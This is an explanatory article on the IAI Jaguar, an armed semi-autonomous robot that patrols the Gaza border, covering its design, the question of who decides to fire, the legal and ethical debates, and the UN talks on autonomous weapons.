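# The IAI Jaguar: an armed semi-autonomous robot built to patrol the Gaza border

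## What the Jaguar is and how it works

The Jaguar is a small, armed, six-wheeled robot built to patrol the fence between Israel and the Gaza Strip. It is an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a land vehicle with no one aboard that drives by remote control, its own software, or both. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms company, developed it with the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which presented it to the public in April 2021. Epsilor (2021), the firm that makes its batteries, credits the work to IAI's subsidiary Elta Systems.

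The IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021) calls the robot "semi-autonomous" in a fairly narrow sense. The Jaguar drives itself to a destination that a person has set, and people keep command of the mission and of the machine gun on top. Nearly all other public information about it also comes from the army, the companies that supplied the parts, or reporters relying on them. Figures for its range or endurance are therefore usually claims by interested parties rather than test results.

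### Guarding the fence without soldiers

The army wanted to reduce the danger to soldiers patrolling the Gaza fence. The IDF (2012) listed snipers, anti-tank missiles and explosives among the threats. In *Remote patrol*, a Times of Israel article from about the end of 2014, Captain Avidav Goldstein, who commanded the army's unmanned-vehicle unit on the Gaza border, added tunnels, abductions and mines. Goldstein said the army did not routinely send troops along the southern part of the fence, because a patrol has to keep to a schedule, which exposes it to ambush.

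The first machines to take over from soldiers were stationary. They used remote weapon stations, which are motorised gun mounts with cameras that a person aims and fires from a screen elsewhere. Armies had bought these for vehicles so that the gunner could stay inside under armour. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying "See-Shoot" RWS Along Gaza* describes how Israel moved the gunner much further away, to an operations centre. The arms maker Rafael put its stations into pillboxes on the border, behind folding shields, and linked them by fibre-optic cable to the centre, where a soldier had to activate and fire the gun. Rafael sold the system as Sentry-Tech, and Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* reported that it was operational, with 7.62 mm machine guns on towers.

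Fixed guns leave gaps in coverage, and they cannot move to inspect something like a footprint. StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2010), which gives no sources, estimated that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole 51-kilometre border. That works for the heavier 12.7 mm gun, which it says has a range of 2,000 metres. With the 7.62 mm gun and its 800-metre range, covering the border would take more than thirty towers.

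An early unmanned patrol vehicle, the AvantGuard of 2006, carried a machine gun and followed planned routes, but StrategyPage judged it good enough for industrial parks and not for the desert along the Gaza border. Egozi's *Automated border* described patrol vehicles from IAI and Elbit, another Israeli arms company, that could follow a preprogrammed route or be driven by remote control. The army introduced the Guardium, a converted Tomcar buggy with nine cameras, a microphone and a megaphone, in 2009 and used it for years. According to The Times of Israel, an operator sent it along a preset route and took over with a steering wheel and pedals when something looked suspicious. In its first week, the Guardium set off a mine that wrecked a section of fence but killed nobody, which Goldstein counted as a success.

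The IDF described the Guardium in 2012 as unarmed. StrategyPage reports that it had a gun turret, perhaps because the manufacturer offered one, but the army is a more reliable source on what its own patrol cars carried. If the Guardium's cameras picked up a person near the fence, soldiers in the control room used the loudspeaker to order the person to stop and called ground forces.

In 2012 the army expected its next patrol vehicle, a larger model based on the Ford F-350 pickup truck with a weapon on top, within two years. In 2015 The Jerusalem Post called the truck the Border Patroller and reported that it was due that year and "can be armed". Julian (2016) reported that the trucks had been operational since February 2016, but they still had no gun and their operators still had to steer them around obstacles in the road. (Her figure of 350 vehicles looks like a misreading of the model name.)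 The Jaguar was supposed to patrol the Gaza fence with a gun and steer around obstacles on its own.

The Jaguar was also part of a larger army project called the "smart and deadly border", sometimes translated as "smart and lethal". According to a later Jerusalem Post article, the project aimed to replace soldiers along the fence with robots, so that fewer soldiers would face anti-tank missiles, sniper fire and fighters coming out of tunnels. It consisted of better observation equipment, quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) that would both gather information and attack, and remotely controlled vehicles that would patrol the road by the fence to detect infiltrators. The plan was public by June 2020, when OECD's *Israel Plans AI-Enabled Armed Robot Border Wall with Gaza* (2020) described armed robots for the border, though this machine-written digest of Arabic press reports is useful for little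 beyond the date. That timing fits The Jerusalem Post's June 2021 report that IAI had developed the Jaguar over the previous year and a half. Sébastien Roblin, a military writer, reported in The National Interest's *Israel’s Newest High-Tech Border Guard* that the robots were also supposed to take over routine patrols, which would free one battalion from guarding the barrier.

### The vehicle

Roblin puts the Jaguar's weight at 1.5 tons and calls the vehicle diminutive. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2021), again without sources, gives the same weight and compares it in size to an SUV. The Jaguar has an electric motor, which StrategyPage describes as quiet. The Jerusalem Post notes its low heat signature, which makes the Jaguar harder to detect with a thermal camera than a vehicle with a hot engine.

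The batteries hold over 16 kilowatt-hours, according to Epsilor, and power the weapon station, radios and sensors as well as the wheels. StrategyPage says the Jaguar runs for 12 hours on a charge. If both numbers are right, the average draw is only about 1.3 kilowatts, less than an electric kettle uses. That seems low for a 1.5-ton vehicle driving over rough ground all day, so the 12 hours probably include a good deal of slow driving or standing watch. When the batteries run low, the vehicle docks at a charging station. Lieutenant Colonel Nathan Kuperstein, head of autonomy and robotics in the IDF's Land Technology Division, compared this to an iRobot vacuum cleaner. It is not quite clear what starts the process. Roblin writes that the Jaguar recharges on a simple command, while The EurAsian Times says it determines for itself when to dock.

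The army lists high-resolution cameras, powerful headlights, transmitters, a loudspeaker for a remote operator to speak through, and "dozens of sensors", which it does not itemise. Two reports say the Jaguar can pick up a person at 1,200 metres by day and 800 metres at night. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Remote Weapon Station* gives the same figures as upper limits ("<1200m" and "<800m") for detecting a human target with the cameras on a version of the Jaguar's gun mount. StrategyPage instead says the Jaguar can "identify" a human at those distances. Detection only means noticing that someone is there, and telling whether that person is holding a rifle or a spade takes a much better picture.

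The accounts also differ on radar. StrategyPage says the Jaguar carries a light radar for navigating in fog and dust. Roblin agrees that the vehicle can work in those conditions, but treats radar as an optional extra and notes that the IDF had not revealed how much it used radar. General Robotics, the Israeli firm that makes the gun mount, lists an optional radar in its brochure, *PITBULL*, but that radar is for tracking moving targets up to 500 metres away, not for navigation.

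### How it drives

A person gives the Jaguar a destination, and the vehicle's software computes a route. As the Jaguar drives, its sensors scan the ground ahead for obstacles and bumps, and the software plots a way around any they find. The IDF, quoted in The EurAsian Times, says the vehicle also avoids collisions and "trampling", presumably of people. According to a German-language forum post by theoderich in *Israel*, which summarises an article on the army's Hebrew website, the Jaguar brakes by itself and climbs slopes of up to 27 per cent, or about 15 degrees. IDF observers and commanders have operational control throughout.

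The Jaguar improves on the Guardium by planning its own route to a given end point and handling obstacles along the way. Somebody had to program the Guardium's route in advance, and the Ford trucks left obstacles to the driver in the control room.

Autonomous driving is harder off the road than on it. A self-driving car on a street can rely on lane markings, a detailed map and a surface that will almost certainly bear its weight. Off the road, software has to judge whether a dark patch is a shadow or a ditch, and whether an obstacle is a bush to push through or a boulder to go around. Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* (2021) cites the defence magazine Janes as saying that autonomous ground vehicles have lagged behind autonomous aircraft and boats because they have to cope with holes and know how much force to apply to get over an obstacle. Goldstein had made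 a similar point about the Ford trucks, whose operators would meet fallen wires, fallen trees and changing terrain once they left the charted path. He also worried about getting information to the vehicle. Roblin reports that the Jaguar's command link has a range of "miles" and finds this impressive, if true, because other armed ground robots have had trouble keeping a connection.

How much of this difficulty the Jaguar faces depends on its job. The patrol route along the fence is a known track that the army maintains and drives repeatedly, so it is about as easy as unpaved ground gets. But according to Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action*, the IDF also wanted to use the vehicle with troops on the move, where it would have to cross unprepared ground. Success on the border road would be weak evidence that it could do that.

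In September 2026, IAI's subsidiary Elta showed Ynetnews its Panda kit, which lets an armoured D9 bulldozer drive from one point to another, clear a route or build an earth barrier by itself. Remotely operated vehicles still generally need one operator each, according to the article, and the company is trying to let one person supervise a whole group.

### The gun

According to the IDF, the Jaguar carries a 7.62 mm MAG, a Belgian-designed general-purpose machine gun that can fire while the vehicle is standing or moving. Shephard, citing the army, says it can carry the Israeli Negev instead. Roblin specifies the 5.56 mm Negev and says the Jaguar carries 400 rounds for the MAG or 500 for the Negev. The MAG fires at least 650 rounds a minute, so 400 rounds would last well under a minute of continuous fire, which is enough for short bursts on a patrol but not for a long fight.

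The gun sits on a Pitbull, a remote weapon station from General Robotics. The brochure lists the station's weight as 70 kilograms in one place and 75 in another; Roblin's figure of around 200 pounds, or 90 kilograms, may include the gun and some ammunition. The mount turns through a full circle at 90 degrees per second and tilts from about 30 degrees below the horizontal to 60 above. Motors stabilise it on two axes, cancelling much of the vehicle's pitching and rolling to keep the barrel aimed. Without this, bullets fired while driving over bumpy ground would scatter widely.

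General Robotics also offers a detector that locates the source of incoming rifle or anti-tank fire up to 500 metres away, and less-lethal weapons for riot control. It is unclear whether any Jaguar carries them. The IDF told Shephard that it planned to add sensors and weapons "according to the mission" after an operational evaluation. A soldier quoted by Roblin said the vehicle could take almost any weapon, including rocket launchers and crowd-dispersal equipment.

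### If someone captures it

Because the Jaguar patrols a hostile border alone, an enemy might capture it, along with its gun, cameras and radios. Every account says the designers planned for this, but the accounts differ on how. The IDF's page says the Jaguar can self-destruct if captured, and Futurism's *Robot Guards* adds that a human operator would normally give the order. The Jerusalem Post says instead that the vehicle transmits its exact position to a drone so that the army can destroy it from the air. Roblin describes a "self-disabling device" that would keep anyone from recovering sensitive components, and also mentions the transmission of coordinates.

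StrategyPage combines all of these, reporting that the classified sensors shut down, the vehicle broadcasts its position, the operator calls in an airstrike or artillery, and self-destruction is kept for emergencies. That would be a sensible design, since it provides a second method if the first fails, but the writer may simply have combined other people's reports. The differences matter for the safety of anyone nearby, who could be harmed by an airstrike on an abandoned vehicle but not by a device that wipes its electronics. The army's statement is the most authoritative, but it is a single sentence on a promotional page and leaves unclear whether "self-destruct" means an explosion.

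### Two kinds of autonomy

A machine can be able to drive itself without being able to shoot by itself, and vice versa. Press coverage of the Jaguar, which can drive itself, often conflates the two abilities.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition does not depend on movement, so it includes a stationary gun whose software picks targets and fires, but excludes a self-driving truck with a gun that a person fires. People in the field say a human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each use of force, and "on the loop" if the machine can use force by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

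In 2015, The Jerusalem Post reported that the IDF planned to use robots that would calculate their own routes and bypass obstacles, but that a human operator would stay in the loop for firepower for the coming decade. The army says the Jaguar also keeps a human in the loop for firing, though some reports describe a mode in which it could fire without an operator.

A vehicle that drives itself does not necessarily have an autonomous gun. In September 2021 IAI showed the REX MKII, a larger armed robot that also drives itself. Rani Avni, deputy head of the company's autonomous systems division, said that its weapon could be made autonomous too, but IAI was not offering that to customers. "It is a decision of the user today," Avni told reporters, adding that neither the system nor the user was mature enough yet.

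## The case for and against an armed robot at the fence

Few people have argued in public about the Jaguar itself. Kuperstein and the army argued for it in 2021, and a handful of reporters objected the same year. The other arguments on both sides come from the wider debate about military robots, which only partly applies to the Jaguar.

### What the robot is supposed to save

Kuperstein said on the IDF's page of April 2021 that the Jaguar "reduces the combat soldier's friction with the enemy". In other words, if the army sends a Jaguar instead of a patrol jeep, a sniper can destroy the vehicle but can't kill anyone in it. An Israeli security official made the same point about remotely operated bulldozers in CTech's *Robots of war*, published about ten months into the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The official said "there won't be a knock on the door of some family" if the enemy destroys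 the machine.

Robot makers, who have a commercial interest, also argue that robots protect soldiers. *'When our robot takes a bullet, it saves a soldier's life'* (Schweiger, 2025) makes this argument in its headline, about the small robots of the Israeli company Roboteam. In 2024 Janes quoted Amir Geva, an IAI executive, on robotic missions "drastically reducing the risk to Israeli troops", but he was referring to unmanned armoured carriers and bulldozers, not the Jaguar.

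The basic logic is hard to fault, but the benefit depends on how many soldiers would otherwise be on the patrol road, and that number may be smaller than the announcements imply. Goldstein says troops did not routinely go to the southern part of the fence. A robot there usefully improves the army's view of the road but does not take anyone out of danger. Roblin, in The National Interest, also expected the Jaguar to work alongside soldiers on foot, who would watch from a safe spot while drones flew overhead. Those soldiers would face less risk than a patrol in a jeep, but they would still be in the field.

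The army also advertises round-the-clock surveillance. Operators still get tired and bored on night shifts, but they can replace one another without driving anywhere. If a charge lasts 12 hours, as StrategyPage reports, covering one stretch of fence continuously would take at least two Jaguars working in turns.

Another argument for the Jaguar is that keeping its operator away from danger could make them slower to shoot. A soldier in a jeep who sees a figure near the fence at night may have seconds to judge, and a wrong guess could be fatal. The Jaguar's operator risks only a vehicle, so they have time to order the person to stop over the loudspeaker, switch on the headlights, drive closer, or wait. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure of a target because it does not have to protect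 itself. Arkin was defending robots that would make such choices themselves, but his argument applies at least as well to a robot with a person at the controls.

This is probably the best argument for the Jaguar from the point of view of someone in Gaza. But it describes what an operator could do, and the army has not published any incident in which a Jaguar operator did it. Waiting also helps only if it brings better information, and at long range the cameras may only ever show that someone is there.

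Liran Antebi of the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, extends the protection argument to civilians. Antebi told CTech in 2024 that Israel invests in unmanned vehicles partly "to minimize the exposure of innocent civilians to harm during combat". Antebi cited moral reasons, and also the practical one that Israel faces more international scrutiny than other countries and needs legitimacy in wartime. Antebi offered no figures comparing casualties with and without robots, which would be needed to show that the vehicles have the intended effect.

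### Would soldiers use force more readily?

The security official who spoke of the knock on the door also said that remote control had changed which missions the army takes on. Commanders would once have "thought ten times" about certain tasks because of the danger to troops, the official said, and now they send a machine. The official meant this as praise and wished for many more of the machines. To a critic, it is an admission that the machine removes the fear of losing soldiers, which is one of the things that keeps armies from using force.

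With robots, the army might patrol more often, closer to the fence and at worse hours, and so encounter more people. Operators might be calmer in each encounter and still shoot more people in total. Nobody outside the army can tell whether this has happened, because outsiders don't have figures on how often patrols met people near the fence and how often they fired, before and after the robots arrived.

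Evidence from elsewhere is of limited help in judging the Jaguar. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that AI-enabled target recognition and weapon guidance are lowering barriers to lethal force in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Those systems help to find targets or steer weapons into them in a full-scale war, while the Jaguar patrols a border road and a person aims its gun through a camera.

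### Machines that cannot tell a civilian from a fighter

Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's arms division, made the best-known objection in September 2021, which Israel Hayom printed in its article on the REX MKII, the larger IAI robot. Docherty said that nobody could trust such weapons to distinguish combatants from civilians, or to judge properly how much harm an attack might do to civilians nearby. Both are legal duties in war and require judgement about context. A man digging near the fence at dusk may be laying a mine or looking for scrap metal, and telling which may depend on knowing what happened there the day before. Docherty added that machines "cannot understand the value of human life", so letting them kill undermines human dignity. This objection would remain even if better cameras one day resolved the worry about mistakes.

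Docherty's objection was to weapons that select whom to shoot without human control. It hardly applies if a person fires the Jaguar's gun, as the army says. It would apply fully to the autonomous firing mode that some reports describe.

The Israeli lawyers Mimran and Dahan also see no legal justification for software that targets people with no human involved. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, a 2024 article about the Israeli army's AI systems, they argue that the law judges an attack by what a reasonable military commander would have done, and that a computer is not a commander.

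Press coverage has sometimes stretched such objections to cover the Jaguar. The Defense Post's *Israel Deploys Semi-Autonomous Machine Gun Robot to Gaza Border* cites an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, as opposing "autonomous and semi-autonomous" weapons. The passages the article quotes mention only autonomous weapons and AI weapons. The letter, from 2015, uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons and explicitly excludes remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The ban its signatories wanted would therefore not cover a Jaguar when a soldier controls the trigger. The letter does raise the concern about readier force, saying that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties but lowers the threshold for going to battle.

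### Protesters, labourers and the blockade

Other objections concern the location more than the technology. Not everyone who approaches the Gaza fence is a fighter. Israel Hayom describes frequent protests there and occasional attempts by militants and "desperate laborers" to enter Israel. Roblin adds that the army has at times responded to the protests with lethal force.

Mass demonstrations that began at the fence in March 2018 had already led the army to introduce a drone that drops tear gas canisters, a spray that stains skin blue, another that smells foul, and a sonic weapon, according to Lappin in *IDF rapidly developing non-lethal systems for Gaza border*. Lieutenant Colonel Mikki Barel, who briefed Lappin, said the aim was to break up crowds well away from the fence, because an incident becomes much more dangerous once people are within metres of it.

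One soldier said that the Jaguar could carry crowd-dispersal equipment, and Roblin inferred that the army might use it against protesters or rioters beyond Gaza as well. Robitzki went further in *Israel Sends Robots Armed with Machine Guns to Palestinian Border*, writing that it was "expected to handle crowd dispersal". The soldier had described only what the mount could hold, and there is no public evidence that the army ever fitted such equipment.

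Critics treat the remark as sinister, but a Jaguar without crowd-control equipment might be worse. Soldiers facing a crowd have tear gas and can fire a single aimed shot. The Jaguar that the army announced has a loudspeaker, headlights and a machine gun, but no less-lethal weapon. The gun, a MAG, has no single-shot setting. A remote mount can cut a burst short, but the MAG is still a poor weapon for wounding one person in a crowd. An operator whose warnings fail would have to choose between doing nothing and using far too much force. Adding tear gas would give the operator another option, but it would also make the robot a tool for policing demonstrations, which is what the critics fear.

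A more fundamental objection concerns the blockade of Gaza, which Israel imposed in 2007 after Hamas took over the territory and says it needs to keep weapons out. In 2021 Israel Hayom wrote that the army was using the Jaguar to help enforce the blockade, and that Gaza's 2 million people had "largely been locked in". Roblin credits the barrier with reducing attacks on nearby Israeli communities and notes that it also cut Gazans off from jobs and emergency medical care. Robitzki calls Gaza an "open-air prison" and the Jaguars its guards, and predicts that the robots will only raise tensions.

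That prediction comes without evidence, but the underlying objection does not depend on it. Someone who thinks the blockade is unjust will object to whatever enforces it, even if a person approves every shot. This is mostly a complaint about Israeli policy, since a jeep full of soldiers would enforce the same blockade. But if the robot means that soldiers no longer die guarding the fence, Israel has less reason to look for another arrangement. Whether people see that as a gain or a loss will depend on whether they think the fence keeps Israelis safe or imprisons Gazans.

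### The rules of war and the rules of policing

Two bodies of law could govern a shot from the Jaguar, and the same shot can be lawful under one and unlawful under the other. Under the rules of war, known as international humanitarian law, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment. Soldiers may not target civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and the expected harm to bystanders must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Under the policing rules, which come from human rights law, officers may fire at someone only to stop a grave threat of death or serious injury, and only if milder means will not work. They may shoot to kill only when they cannot otherwise protect life.

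At most borders the policing rules apply, because a person climbing the fence is at worst a smuggler. The Gaza fence is a harder case because Israel and Hamas have fought an armed conflict across it for years. A squad may lay a mine there one night, and a labourer looking for work may cross at the same place the next. The rules of war allow the army to attack the squad, but neither set of rules allows it to shoot the labourer merely for crossing. An operator therefore has to work out from a screen which kind of person is there before knowing which rules apply.

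Lawyers disagree most about protests. In 2018 Israeli and Palestinian human rights groups asked Israel's High Court to strike down orders that allowed live fire at "main inciters" in the crowds at the fence. The government answered that the demonstrations were part of the armed conflict with Hamas. It accepted that a form of policing rules still applied to them, but said these rules allowed soldiers, as a last resort, to shoot at inciters' legs if the crowd threatened to break through. On 24 May three judges unanimously rejected the petitions. They accepted the government's legal framework and declined to second-guess how soldiers were applying it.

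A UN commission of inquiry came to nearly the opposite conclusion in February 2019. It counted 189 Palestinians killed at the demonstrations between 30 March and the end of 2018, 183 of them by live ammunition. The commission regarded the protests as civilian and applied ordinary human rights law, which does not allow someone to be shot for being a "main inciter". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the live fire against demonstrators was unlawful in all but two incidents. Israel rejected the report.

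Soldiers fired all those shots, since the Jaguar did not yet exist. But both the court and the commission applied some form of policing rules to the protests, and those rules do not let anyone kill to save a machine. A firebomb thrown at a soldier can threaten a life, but if one were thrown at a Jaguar, the operator could justify lethal fire only by pointing to a danger to some other person, such as a resident of an Israeli village behind the fence. Using a robot ought therefore to narrow the legal grounds for shooting at a crowd, which makes the restraint its supporters describe closer to an obligation. The army keeps its open-fire orders secret, so outsiders cannot check whether Jaguar operators have stricter ones.

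### The UN talks

There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The convention's review conference in November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions"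 were removed from the text on the last night of bargaining. An expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, said it regretted the outcome.

If a human fires the robot's gun, the robot would almost certainly fall outside the rules under discussion. The expert group's draft of June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by their human operator, and Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats target selection as the core of that definition. The US military similarly calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected, according to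 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Israeli army uses "semi-autonomous" to describe how the Jaguar drives, which has probably added to the confusion. But because the draft covers any weapon that "can" select and engage targets on its own, the Jaguar might count as autonomous if it has a working autonomous firing mode, even if operators almost never switch that mode on.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

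Much of the disagreement depends on two questions of fact, though no information about the Jaguar will settle whether the blockade is just. The first question is who decides to fire. If a person always does, Docherty's objection mostly doesn't apply to the Jaguar, and supporters can fairly say the operator has time to think. If the software sometimes decides, the operator may not be involved at all.

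A second question is whether the robot works well enough to replace soldiers. The argument that it protects them depends on this, because a Jaguar that needs troops nearby to watch over it or rescue it would keep few of them out of danger. Hamas fighters broke through the fence on 7 October 2023, and Mimran and Dahan concluded from the attack that border technology can only complement people.

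## Who decides to fire

The army has not published its procedure for opening fire with the Jaguar, but soldiers, reporters and the maker of the gun mount have described most of the steps. The remaining steps may be similar to those for the older remote-controlled guns along the fence, although nobody has confirmed this.

### One encounter, step by step

Either the machine or a soldier could be the first to notice someone walking toward the fence from the Gaza side. The Pitbull's software can pick out movement in the video, according to Army Recognition's *DEFEA 2021* (2021), a trade-show report on the mount. Soldiers also watch the border on screens. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes the observation room at Nahal Oz, where soldiers controlled fixed cameras and machine guns five years before the Jaguar appeared. Each soldier had three screens with five views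 apiece. When someone came too close to the fence, the soldier marked the spot with a red diamond, which set off a siren and sent the location up the chain of command or to troops in the field.

The soldier then has to work out who the person is. At a border post nearby, a soldier lent the reporter, Emily Harris, his binoculars. She saw a red tractor, and he told her that was a farmer. Then he pointed out a man sitting in an olive grove with a motorcycle and said the man belonged to Hamas, but Harris does not report how the soldier knew.

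General Robotics advertises software that would do part of this work. Defense Update, in an article that relies heavily on the company, reports that the Pitbull can automatically designate targets, such as "an armed person", which can help set priorities. The article gives no error rate. Even a correct label would not settle whether the army may shoot. A soldier who sees the label on her screen may also look less carefully herself.

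A human operator gives the warning through a loudspeaker, which the IDF describes as remote-controlled. StrategyPage says the operator can use it to tell intruders that the Jaguar has spotted them.

The best evidence on who decides to fire is a soldier's statement in a video, which Roblin quotes in The National Interest. The soldier said that surveillance teams operate the machines "under the commander's instructions", and that someone in the control room always deals with any threat. So a person is in charge, at least by the army's account. It is less clear whether that person needs a commander's permission for each shot or works under standing orders.

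The operator selects the target by touching it on a screen. Roblin calls this a "touch and fire" interface, and Army Recognition describes the control unit as a touch screen in a jacket with buttons and several layers of firing safety. In this mode a human chooses the target, which is the step that matters most in the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon.

The machine then aims the gun. A laser measures the distance, software tracks the target across the picture, and motors turn the gun to follow. The software also has to aim ahead of anyone who is moving, because a bullet from the MAG takes roughly four-tenths of a second to travel 300 metres, and a person running across the line of fire covers more than a metre and a half in that time. Hitting a moving person from a moving vehicle would be hard without automatic tracking, which Roblin and General Robotics both describe.

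The operator fires the gun. The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2021 that soldiers could operate it remotely "against suspicious objects or people". The rules of war and the rules of policing are both stricter about whom soldiers may shoot, but the phrase is the newspaper's and not an army order.

### How much time the operator has

The author calculated the times below from the reported detection ranges; they are not army figures. They are for a person heading straight for a stationary Jaguar, walking at 1.4 metres per second or running at 4.

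| Distance when first seen | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 m (full range by day) | 14 min 17 s | 5 min |
| 800 m (full range at night) | 9 min 31 s | 3 min 20 s |
| 300 m | 3 min 34 s | 1 min 15 s |

Even 75 seconds is enough for a person to warn someone approaching on foot and decide whether to shoot, so the army has little reason to let software do the firing.

In practice the operator will often have less time than this. Several of those fourteen minutes could pass between detecting a person and being able to tell whether the person is carrying a rifle. Trees, buildings and folds in the ground may also hide people until they are much closer. A gunman can also fire from a distance. If the operator first sees him at 800 metres and he opens fire from 300, he has only 500 metres to cover, which takes just over two minutes at a run. A team with an anti-tank missile could fire from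 beyond the detection range, leaving the operator no time. Any wait for a commander's approval further reduces the operator's time.

### When software times the shot

In June 2022 General Robotics announced a new version of its mount, the Smart-AI Pitbull. Valpolini (2022), in *General Robotics introduces the AI-powered Pitbull RCWS at Eurosatory 2022*, reports that the operator decides to fire at a target by pointing at it and pulling the trigger, and the software then works out the right moment to fire.

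The company's Shark, a naval mount based on the Pitbull, shows more clearly how this works. On a small boat the gun and the target both keep moving, so a shot fired the instant the trigger is pulled would often miss. According to Defense Advancement's *New Remote Controlled Weapon Station for Light Boats* (2022), when the operator pulls the trigger, the mount calculates where the target is about to be, points the gun there, and only then fires a burst. The company claims hit accuracy of about 70 per cent. The Pitbull probably works in much the same way, since General Robotics describes a target prediction algorithm in both products.

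Shahar Gal, the company's chief executive, said that these functions leave the human "always in control". Gal also said that customers can switch off the shot timing, because "some users want to maintain full control of the weapon at all times". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if users have full control with the function off, they must have less with it on.

How much of the decision the operator makes depends on how long the software can delay the shot. Tank gunners have long used systems that hold a shot for an instant after the trigger pull, until the barrel lines up with the sight, and few people would say that the tank had decided to fire. A delay of a fifth of a second on the Pitbull would be no different. But if the software can wait several seconds for a good shot, the person on the screen may have put his hands up in the meantime, or a child may have run up beside him.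 The operator would have approved the shot before that happened. It would then matter whether releasing the trigger cancels the shot, and whether the software's aim can drift from the chosen person to someone next to him. The published descriptions cover neither point.

The delay can also protect people. The Israeli company Smart Shooter sells a rifle sight that works on a similar principle and advertises it with the example of a gunman hiding behind a hostage. The soldier selects the gunman and pulls the trigger, and the computer makes what the company calls the "split-second decision" about when to fire. A machine gun that fires only when it is likely to hit should scatter fewer bullets around a border where farmers work. This helps only if the operator chose the right target, because the software also makes a mistaken choice more deadly.

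A person still chooses whom to shoot with or without this function, so the Pitbull would not count as an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. Nobody outside the army and its suppliers knows which functions the army's Jaguars use. Valpolini mentions the Jaguar only as a vehicle that uses the mount's "self-awareness functions". Defense Update uses that term for features that prevent collisions and stop the gun from firing into set zones, to protect the vehicle and friendly troops nearby. The army introduced the Jaguar a year before the company announced Smart-AI. The army may have updated the mounts since then, with or without turning on the shot timing.

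### The report that the Jaguar can fire by itself

The claim that a Jaguar can fire without an operator seems to come from one journalist, Arie Egozi. Roblin quotes him as writing in Shephard that "where necessary, pre-programmed scenarios enable the UGV to fire autonomously". That sentence is not in the free part of Shephard's article. The quotation begins with an ellipsis, so some context is missing, and it does not name Egozi's source. The free part does say that soldiers control the machine gun from a remote command post. Both statements could be true if remote control is the normal mode and the pre-programmed scenarios are an exception.

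"Scenarios" could mean several things. Roblin took the sentence to mean firing without direct human command, and thought such a mode might be useful in combat if something disrupted the link to the operator. The word might instead refer to drones, which Roblin says the Pitbull can track and shoot at. A drone can arrive in seconds, so there is a stronger case for automatic fire against drones than against people. It could also refer to return fire. Defense Update says a Pitbull with the optional fire detector can "trigger responding measures" when someone shoots at the vehicle, but those measures could be anything from turning a camera to firing the gun. Egozi was also writing about plans to use the Jaguar alongside mobile troops, in roles that included ambush and attack. The army could want an autonomous mode for those missions without ever using it at the fence.

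If the scenarios do let the gun fire at people, it makes little difference that a human programmed them in advance. Under a December 2025 draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. For example, a robot instructed to fire at anyone who crosses a certain line at night would itself pick out the person and shoot, and Docherty objected to weapons of that kind.

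StrategyPage made a similar claim in October 2021, that both the Jaguar and the larger REX MKII "can be programmed to fire autonomously in certain situations". This is probably not independent confirmation. Roblin's article was already out by mid-September, when the magazine ran it as *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* (2021), and StrategyPage's wording is close to the sentence that article quotes. StrategyPage also repeats Roblin's weight and detection ranges, and names no sources. It includes some details that Roblin lacks, such as the 12-hour battery life, so it could have had a separate source for the firing claim. But it applies the claim to the REX MKII as well, and IAI had said a month earlier that it was not offering customers that capability.

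### What the army and IAI say

The army's English page is weak evidence that the Jaguar cannot fire by itself, though it is often taken as a denial that it can. The phrase "full operational control" comes at the end of a sentence about how the robot drives to a destination and gets around obstacles, and The Jerusalem Post used the same phrase in a sentence about planning routes. The phrase presumably covers the gun too, but the army did not say so.

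The EurAsian Times is much clearer, reporting that the control of firing "will be purely manual and according to human discretion". This sentence follows a quotation from the IDF but is outside the quotation marks, so it may be the newspaper's paraphrase or its own addition. The quotation does not appear on the army's English page, which suggests that the newspaper had another army text, possibly the Hebrew article on the army's website that theoderich links to. "Purely manual" can't be literally true, because the gun tracks its target automatically. At most it means that a person decides whether to fire.

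IAI has spoken more openly about autonomous weapons when discussing the REX MKII. VOA Learning English reports that IAI developed that vehicle with the ability to fire by itself but offered a version without it. Avni explained why in September 2021, as quoted by Israel Hayom: "The maturity of the system or the user is not there yet." A month later, in The Jewish Press (2021), Avni said ground vehicles might become fully autonomous further in the future, but that a person would still approve the use of weapons.

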